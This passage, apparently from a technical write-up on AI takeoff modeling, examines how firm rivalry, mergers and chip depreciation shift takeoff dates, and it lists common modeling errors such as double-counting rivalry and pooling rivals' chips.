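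The winner-take-all rows differ only in when firms race. Firms might race early because they expect the first capable system to win the market, or late because they learn only during takeoff how much the market is worth. The size of the prize doesn't determine when they race, so a modeler has to specify what firms believe before AI reaches 20%.

A merger has two opposing effects. The merged firm inherits all four chip stocks, so it can immediately train a model with four times as much computation as each firm could alone. But with no rivals, it spends only about a third of what the four firms spent together, so as chips wear out, its stock shrinks relative to what the separate firms would have had. If 30% wear out each year, as in GATE, then after one year the merged firm has 2.4 times as many chips as each separate firm would have had, and after three years it has 1.5 times as many.

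If the firms had been sharing their discoveries, the merger also slows research, and after about two and a half years the accumulated losses from the cut in software research outweigh the gains from the larger chip stock. If they had been keeping their discoveries secret, the merged firm's research budget is about 30% larger than any of them had before, and the merger speeds up progress from the start.

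### Errors that resemble an effect of competition

The 77% growth planned for 2026 already reflects rivalry, as Davidson's growth rates do, so adding a premium for rivalry would count it twice. If a modeler raised the continuous rate from 57% to 67% to represent an AI race, this double counting would shorten takeoff from 5.4 years to 5.0. The error can be detected by running the model with today's firms, because modeled spending will exceed actual spending. It is safer to fit the equilibrium rule to actual spending first, then remove the rivals and see how far spending falls.

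Pooling rivals' chips makes the largest training run grow whenever a firm enters, even if no existing firm has bought anything. With four equal firms, this mistake puts both milestones 1.5 years too early. Takeoff length is still correct if the number of firms never changes, so a modeler who checks only the length will miss the mistake. Comparing each firm's largest run with the chips that firm owns would catch it.

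If chip prices are fixed, output in the simulation grows exactly as fast as budgets. In the 77% case, that means continuous growth of 57% a year, well above the 40% Davidson thought was the most chipmakers could plausibly manage. This makes the simulated takeoff more than a year too short.

It is easy to mistake an earlier date of full automation for a faster takeoff. In the early-racing case with AI research, that date alone would not show that takeoff had lengthened from 3.0 years to 4.6. Publishing the start and end dates of takeoff for each rule avoids this mistake and shows whether a longer takeoff comes from an earlier start or a later finish.

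Neither date includes the time it takes organizations to adopt AI. Davidson expected competition to limit deployment delays in some strategically important fields. Competition could therefore speed up AI's effect on those fields even if the dates of both milestones stay the same.
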